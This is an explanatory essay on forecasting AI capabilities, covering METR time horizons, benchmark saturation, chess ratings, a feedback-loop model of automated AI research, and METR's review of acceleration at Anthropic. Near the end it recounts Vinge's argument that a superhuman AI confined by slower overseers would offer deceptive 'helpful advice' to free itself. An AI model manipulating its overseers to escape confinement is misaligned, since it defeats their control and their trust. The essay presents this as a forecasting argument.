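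The level of any one horizon is much less certain than the rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human baseliners were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is a real possibility, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 revised tasks that take eight hours or more.

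Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 60 minutes, so the progress between them covered almost all of the 2-to-30-minute range. This may explain some of the acceleration that METR measured in 2024, but it cannot explain the later growth, which took place entirely above 30 minutes.

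### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite adds some tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones and others that are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

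A month of 167 working hours is about two doublings from a 40-hour week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one month in mid-2027. If growth fell back to the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2028. METR's original paper extrapolated to 2030. A large error in the growth rate would shift this milestone by about seven months, but it would shift later milestones more. A horizon of one year of work, about 2,000 hours, would be 20 months away at the faster rate and more than three years away at the slower one.

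The results for tasks that require judgement were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction cannot be checked this way, and it may take years to learn whether it succeeded. A forecaster who applies the time horizon for checkable tasks to all research assumes that skill at those tasks carries over to tasks that require judgement.

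Horizons already differ widely between kinds of work. The note from METR puts them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from capability indices with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay would correct the forecast.

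A small direct test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

Measurement is getting harder mainly because long tasks are scarce and take people so much time to complete. If METR wanted 300 varied tasks of one working week each, a single human attempt at every task would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work, and many attempts fail. With too few long tasks, the estimates become less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that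 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Evaluators then have to rely on other evidence. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on checkable tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on a single task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

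### Which height on the graph means which ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, object to this way of forecasting. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* they accept that a line which has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they argue that nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill, or where on the line a model becomes able to kill everyone, so developers can only find out by building the model.

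The history of pretraining loss mostly supports them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure of progress. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. When OpenAI published the loss series, Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but this forecast will be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't name the abilities. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 also shows that models with the same loss can have very different abilities.

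OpenAI did better with a narrower question, predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The predictions, described in the GPT-4 report, were accurate for most levels of difficulty. Smaller models could already solve some of the problems, and their success rate rose smoothly. The report also describes a failure of prediction on a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Models had been getting worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

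Time horizons answer part of the objection because they are defined by the tasks an AI can do. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she already thought the forecast was much too low. METR's later figure of about a working week is 1.7 times her central estimate, or less than one doubling. The comparison is rough because the two suites of tasks differ, but a forecast that is off by one doubling still gives useful warning of what software engineers will face.

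The answer holds only for tasks like those in the suite. We can't infer an AI's skill at persuasion or weapons design from a 40-hour time horizon in software, and nobody can safely run a pass-or-fail test of the abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Their objection is therefore strong against forecasts based on loss, weaker against forecasts of time horizons a year or two ahead, and largely unanswered for dangerous abilities that developers have not yet observed in any form.

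Even the meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. In its note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do the job of someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or of someone who works without contact with anyone. The suite has no tasks that would settle the question.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

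In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks where AI already has some minimal competence, and badly for tasks where it has almost none. One example is a table of AI abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. It includes no programming, mathematics, image generation, reading comprehension or question answering. A forecaster who expected only improvements in the listed abilities would have missed nearly everything that made AI important by 2025.

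Economists made similar mistakes, describing AI in ways that fitted the systems of their time but not later ones. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, just as deep learning was making such rules unnecessary. Others later described AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction, shortly before models began to generate text and pictures.

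A little arithmetic shows why an ability can seem to come from nowhere. Suppose a task has fifty steps, and one mistake ruins it.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would most likely fail all twenty tasks in a test and score zero, the same as a model with no relevant skill. A forecaster who could measure single steps would see steady progress, but nobody knows what the steps are for tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations is a zero of this kind. It gives forecasters no trend to extend, and it is compatible with success next year or much later.

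For such tasks Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that the task is possible and sets an upper limit on the resources needed. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a thirty-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train an equally capable system, given a good enough learning algorithm. Frontier training runs passed that figure around 2023. For most tasks, developers can also collect as much data as a person takes in, but they don't yet have a good enough algorithm.

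Erdil uses evolution to estimate how much computation it takes to find such an algorithm. Evolution found one with at most about 10^45 operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. Suppose AI developers have already used 10^30 operations, the upper end of Erdil's range, and that the total needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45. Another thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

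The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10^36 operations were enough, the same calculation would give 50% instead of 20%. The argument is good evidence that human-level AI does not need impossible resources, but it can hardly determine when such AI will arrive.

It does better at predicting the order in which AI will match people at different tasks. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time to refine science, so people should have less of an advantage over machines in scientific reasoning than in handling objects. For this reason, Erdil expected science to be more open to automation than economists thought. Since then, AI has produced major mathematical results, while robots still have trouble making coffee. Erdil had some relevant evidence when he made the forecast, because reasoning models had already improved sharply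 at mathematics, but it was more accurate than a projection from the tasks that AI did best in 2016.

### Measuring above the human level

Most tests become less informative well before AI surpasses people at everything. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, became saturated, meaning the best models scored so high that further progress hardly showed. Humanity's Last Exam was written as a harder successor. According to Understanding AI, the best model scored 13.4% when that test came out in early 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools.

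The stitching formula shows how much information test scores lose near 100%. With steepness 1, a rise from 98% to 99% reflects the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a test with 1,000 questions, the larger rise is nearly eight times the statistical error, while the smaller one is less than twice the error. A few mistakes in the answer key are enough to hide the smaller rise completely. Harder questions would solve this problem, but beyond expert level people are increasingly unable to write them and mark the answers.

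Time horizons also can't be measured on tasks that no human has completed, because a task's length is the time a human takes to do it. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century, for example, has no obvious length. Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence that requires comparing an AI with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Running that comparison once would take at least 100,000 years of expert labour.

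A system that could do any task a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than exponentially. Nobody knows when, and the data provide little evidence. In the AI Futures Project's timeline model, which METR's note cites as an example, changing the one parameter that controls this effect moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

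Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the Evaluation Problem and suggest several replacements for tests that people set and mark. One is to have AI systems compete against each other, for example in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game needs no human to judge the quality of the play and gets harder as the opponents improve, but it measures only relative strength at that game.

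AI systems could also set problems for one another if the answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number or a computer-verifiable proof. This would keep tests difficult at any level of ability, but it would cover only abilities with checkable answers. METR's results also suggest that current models are poor at deciding what is worth testing.

Compression tests would measure the same thing as pretraining loss, because a system that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. They need no human baseline and stay informative until scores approach the floor E. But like loss, they would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

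Economic output is the measure closest to what people want to know, but it reflects ability slowly and indirectly because it also depends on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise. Falling costs would raise output even if AI's abilities stayed the same, and a new ability may add nothing to output for years while regulators decide whether to allow it.

### Chess after the human champion

Chess is the best evidence that measurement can continue past the human level. The Elo system gives each player a rating R and predicts the score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a point:

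expected score of A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and 400 points means 91%. This is the stitching formula in other units, with opponents in place of tests. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A leads C by 400, even if they have never played each other. Such a chain can connect modern chess programs to the grandmasters who played earlier programs, even though few people now play the best programs on equal terms.

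In 1983 the chess program Belle reached a rating of about 2,250, the level of an American master. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. The best programs now exceed 3,600 on the lists that compare them with one another. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, the highest rating any person has reached, would give him an expected score of less than 2% against these programs.

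A forecaster in 1997 who extended the line through the first two data points, at about 39 rating points a year, would have predicted a rating of roughly 3,900 for 2026. That is about 300 points too high, but the forecast would have been right that programs would far surpass human players. The calculation is only approximate, because the ratings come from different pools and Deep Blue's is based on very few games. Even so, programs kept improving past the level of the human champion, and their progress remained measurable.

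Several features of chess made this possible, and most kinds of important work lack them. The rules do not change, every game ends in a result that both sides accept, and two programs can play thousands of games overnight. A rating also needs opponents of similar strength. If one program wins every game, we learn that it is better than the others but not by how much, and the leading AI system in a field of research might have no rival close enough for a useful comparison.

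Chess players also want what the rating measures, which is winning at chess. A research system with the equivalent of 3,600 points would be useful for its discoveries, and its wins against other systems would predict those discoveries only if the contests resembled the research. Medicine, for example, has no opponent to beat, and a single clinical trial can take longer than the year between Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov in 1996 and its victory in 1997.

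## What happens to the trend when AI does AI research

The trends in compute, loss and time horizons come from years in which people did nearly all the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which creates a feedback loop in which better software does more of the research that improves software. This loop affects the capability trend more directly than any other interaction, and the simplest model of it has one unknown number.

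### A model with one unknown

Let R be all the effort that has ever gone into research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. Suppose that each doubling of R brings r doublings of A:

A = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. As long as people do the work, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties it to A. On a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year is proportional to A. In suitable units,

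dR/dt = A = R^r

If the clock starts at full automation with R = 1, the solution is

R(t) = (1 − (r − 1)t)^(−1/(r − 1))

If r is above 1, the outer bracket reaches zero after 1/(r − 1) years, and both R and A go to infinity. That takes five years if r = 1.2 and ten years if r = 1.1. Growth is exponential if r = 1. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

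| r | Software efficiency after 1 year (start = 1) | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 10 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 21 | 512 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 55 | 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 276 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 15,625 | infinite since year 5 |

These times assume that in the first year AI researchers supply as much effort as people supplied in all the years before. For r between 1.1 and 1.2, software would then initially improve about threefold a year, roughly the current rate. If automation immediately multiplied research effort by eight, each of these times would be one-eighth as long, and with r = 1.2, divergence would come after seven and a half months.

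Since nothing real becomes infinite, the divergence marks the point where the model stops applying, for instance because the software is close to the best possible. The model shows that it is hard to tell from early data whether progress is heading for divergence. After one year, the projections for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by about a third, which is less than the disagreement between published estimates of today's algorithmic progress. After four years, the projections differ by a factor of 13. An estimate of r as 1.2, give or take 0.2, is consistent with divergence after two and a half years, at any later time, or never.

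### How large r is

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI algorithms had improved with how fast research effort had grown. They concluded that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, which means an r above 1. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If r is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 58%. Growth would diverge in less than five months if r were 3.6, but would slow down from the first day if r were 0.4.

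A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. When effort grows at a steady rate, r is the logarithm of the yearly growth in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. Multiplying the trends in spending and hardware gives a factor of 3.75 a year for compute. With the weights in Tadepalli's model, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, research effort grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

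| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han, small training runs) | 0.7 |
| 3 times (lower estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues) | 1.2 |
| 6 times (higher estimate) | 2.0 |

Some of these estimates of the same quantity are above 1 and others are below it, even with the growth in effort held fixed. Also, nobody outside the companies knows that growth well.

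Estimates of r vary even more across other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Their figures still imply an r of about 5 for chips, because density grew so much faster than effort, although people often cite the finding as evidence that progress exhausts itself. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply an r of about 0.3. AI software could resemble either, and knowing that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to tell which.

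### What the model leaves out

AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. In Tadepalli's model, automation with a fixed stock of chips raises only the labour term, and the equation becomes

dR/dt = R^(0.55r)

Growth now diverges only if r is above 1.8. But better algorithms may also reduce the computation that experiments need. If an advance halves it for every experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, and the threshold falls back to 1. Some advances, however, show their value only in very large training runs, and testing those will still take a lot of computation. Whether an r of 1.2 is enough therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. The companies have data on this that outsiders mostly lack.

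Some steps take calendar time no matter how clever the researcher is. gw (2026) reports in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. If a new generation of models takes seven months and the final training run takes half of that, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace, unless developers settled for shorter runs. Chip factories take even longer to build, so each cycle of a feedback loop that depended on new factories would take years.

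The model also leaves out something that makes divergence more likely. It treats software as the only technology that improves, but AI can also work on chip design. Davidson and colleagues extended the model to a network of technologies in a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued in April 2026. In their framework, the strength of the whole network decides whether growth explodes, so loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. A case with two technologies shows how. Let H be the efficiency of hardware, with its own returns s, and let AI research on both grow with A × H. If both start from the same point,

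dR/dt = R^r × R^s = R^(r + s)

With r = 0.7 and s = 0.5, neither software nor hardware could sustain accelerating growth alone, but r and s sum to 1.2, and the two technologies together diverge in five years. Studying each one separately would miss this explosion. This simple model overstates the feedback, because a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the most thorough case against the idea. Part of his case rests on two limits already described, that ideas get harder to find and that the slowest step limits any process, and on the fact that resources are finite. The figures for chips show that r can be high even when ideas get harder to find. Bottlenecks and finite resources are better objections, but they mainly limit how far and how fast the loop can run, and give no reason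 to expect it to stop near the human level.

Thorstad also points to fields such as chess, in which exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale, since a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. dprkay similarly notes that a straight line on an AI capability index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. The feedback loop depends on how much research a better system gets done, which these scales don't measure.

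His remaining argument is that few processes accelerate for long, so the claim that this one will needs unusually strong evidence. That seems right against confident predictions of divergence. It is weaker against the prediction of a short burst, which doesn't require r to exceed 1. If r is 0.8 and automation multiplies research effort by eight, growth slows from the start and never diverges, but software still becomes 46 times as efficient in the first year. At the current rate of threefold a year, that gain would take about three and a half years.

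### What METR found at Anthropic

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is an unreliable way to measure the feedback loop. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and judged that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

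METR then took a more direct approach, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

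The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one slope to the months from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to the months since.

| Estimate | Recent slope as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main result | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

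The main result implies that one year now brings about as much progress as two years did before. In dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the index now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies that it used to rise by about 15 points a year. If the new slope holds, the confidence interval therefore allows for a rise of 23 to 43 points over the next year.

METR suggested that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, a condition AP (2026) omitted when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The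 condition is worth keeping because, in METR's other results from November, models failed to design a single useful evaluation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI would contribute about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else about 0.2. On those figures, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI would multiply that by about 1.6 to give the current pace.

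This is good evidence that the loop exists, but little evidence about the value of r. In the simple model with r = 1.2, a fully automated laboratory takes two and a half years to double its pace. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in about a year, before full automation. Most of the gain probably came from AI taking over more of the work. That speeds up research whatever the value of r, but only until there is no work left to take over. After that, whether the pace keeps rising depends on r.

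METR did find something that bears on r. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration towards RSI (recursive self-improvement). But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can check the arithmetic on the index but largely have to trust the reasoning about causes.

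### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

OpenAI's slope on the public index doubled in 2024, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale. The most serious alternative to the feedback-loop explanation, raised by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may have been the same change a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. And if AI research assistants had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the industry's frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, which it isn't.

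METR's lower estimate across all developers fits this account well. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. The account explains later progress less well, because a one-off change of method should change the slope only once, and the pace at Anthropic may still be rising.

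The estimated acceleration depends on how one fits the trend lines. dprkay refitted the data on the assumption that Anthropic's large Mythos models brought a single jump, followed by a steeper trend, and got a new slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. dprkay's working hypothesis is that the acceleration factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because only a steeper slope would keep widening the gap from the old trend. According to Mowshowitz, the data from released models alone could still fit a jump with no lasting change, but the data from unreleased models rule this out.

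Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it, and one calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

The result surprised close observers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic came closer in its public risk report in August, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

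That small difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. When a threshold lies within the measurement's error range, even people with all the data may not know whether it has been crossed.

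### Two loss curves

Pretraining loss is a second measure for the same period. Cotra and Denain got their sevenfold figure by fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten.

The range in which OpenAI expects "transformative capabilities" begins at a loss of 0.70, and an unreleased model had reached 0.732 in November. A loss of 0.70 is two and a half months away at the new rate of progress, or about a year and a half away at the old one.

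Part of the break in the trend may not be real. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Even if the break is real, AI doing research may not have caused it. gw offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. That period ended with a model that appeared around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The break in the curve falls at almost exactly that point. After fixing its pretraining, OpenAI could apply the accumulated human research and train on chips it had acquired in the meantime, and it had enough time for another large run in the five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't insist that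 this happened but calls it the null hypothesis, the default that any other explanation has to improve on.

The two accounts predict different losses for the end of 2027. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If a backlog caused the break, the rate should drop back towards that average once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and the loss at the end of 2027 should be around 0.69. If the current rate continues, the loss would be around 0.56. Two years of delayed human research could hardly explain a value near 0.56, though such a value would not prove that AI had done the work.

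Anthropic's curve is a useful comparison because the company had no similar pause. The version Kaplan published in December included three unreleased models. 机器之心 lists the values, and a selection of them shows how loss and ability changed. The article dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic's announcement is dated November.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
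| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

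Whether the fall in Anthropic's loss has sped up depends on which models are included. From Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) to Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250), the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell by 0.022 a year for released models, hardly any faster. If the November endpoint is the unreleased model instead, the rate is 0.043 a year, about double.

That second comparison, however, mixes release dates with the dates of unreleased models. A model has usually existed inside the company for some time before its release. The unreleased model of August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out three months later. If the November model is also released after three months, the rate between releases is 0.030 a year, or one and a half times the old rate. This seems the fairest reading of the curve, though it is based on very few models.

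A METR update, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR added that part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss was flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's explanation for much of the sevenfold break, but a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic.

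### Why the capability indices did not bend in February

A sevenfold change in the rate of pretraining progress should show up in what models can do, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, MCI, has a break around February 2026. Techkoll describes a possible reason, which three METR researchers proposed in a note of 5 December. They present it as a hypothesis, and the note's format gets less review than METR's full reports.

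Their idea starts from the long reasoning that models now write before they answer. A model's score depends on how well it predicts each token and on how much it gains from writing more of them. Loss measures only the prediction. Both indices let models write at length, so their scores reflect both abilities. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models learned to make much better use of long reasoning while their loss barely moved. Since early 2026, their loss has fallen quickly.

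The index could have stayed straight through all this only if the gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That is a coincidence, but not an absurd one, because a company must divide a limited number of chips and researchers between the two.

Benchmarks that leave little room for long attempts can be used to test the hypothesis. One is WeirdML V2, which gives a model five tries to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three other measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on WeirdML V2. This is what we would expect if the 2024 acceleration came mainly from better use of extra output. WeirdML V2 scores should now rise faster for OpenAI's 2026 models, and the hypothesis is doubtful if they don't.

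dprkay suggests a less flattering possibility, that indices of this kind tend to produce straight lines. People write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers train their models in response to the benchmarks. An index built from such tests could stay straight through a real acceleration.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but no maximum, and this view fits the evidence so far. If so, OpenAI's falling loss guarantees a better starting point for reinforcement learning, and the resulting abilities could still be higher than either curve suggests. Forecasters who extend the loss curve predict a sharp acceleration, while those who extend the index predict none. The published data do not yet show which forecast is more accurate.

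### Forecasts that turn on the loop

The best-known scenario built around this loop is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, automated research leads to superintelligence before the end of 2027. Mowshowitz says METR's estimate for Anthropic is several months ahead of that schedule. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation and projected that a Claude model would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

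Dwarkesh Patel came to a similar view only recently. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for his new forecast. That progress may not carry over to AI research, because a proof needs no experiments and a computer can check it at once.

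Ege Erdil remains much more cautious. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040, but that year alone doesn't reflect the chance he gave to a much faster scenario.

These forecasts are of different events, so their dates are not exactly comparable. But a ten-year disagreement is small compared with the differences in timing that the loop alone could produce. In the simple model, a millionfold improvement in software after full automation takes four and a half years if r is 1.2, seven years if it is 1.1, and 36 years if it is 0.9. Two forecasters could agree on every measurement published in 2026 and still choose different values of r.

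## Predicting a system that is smarter than the forecaster

Disputes about the returns to research mostly concern when AI will pass the human level. Once it has, forecasters must predict the actions of a system that reasons better than they do. Some writers think this is impossible, but others think the system's results may be easy to predict even when its actions are not.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded".

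Vinge reasoned from an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people can test plans in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran these simulations much faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us, and would design their own successors. According to Vinge, science-fiction writers were the first to notice the difficulty of predicting what would follow. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they "felt an opaque wall across the future" only a short way ahead.

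Vinge still made predictions about what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows. He also argued that nobody could keep one confined. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, although Vinge could not say what that advice would be.

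### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can be confident about the outcome a smarter system will reach without being able to predict its actions. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not do this, but they knew that it would steer the game towards a win. *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with a weaker player, Mr. G. An observer who knows little chess would guess either player's next move in the same way, by looking for the best move available. Believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only the probability that the observer gives to Kasparov winning.

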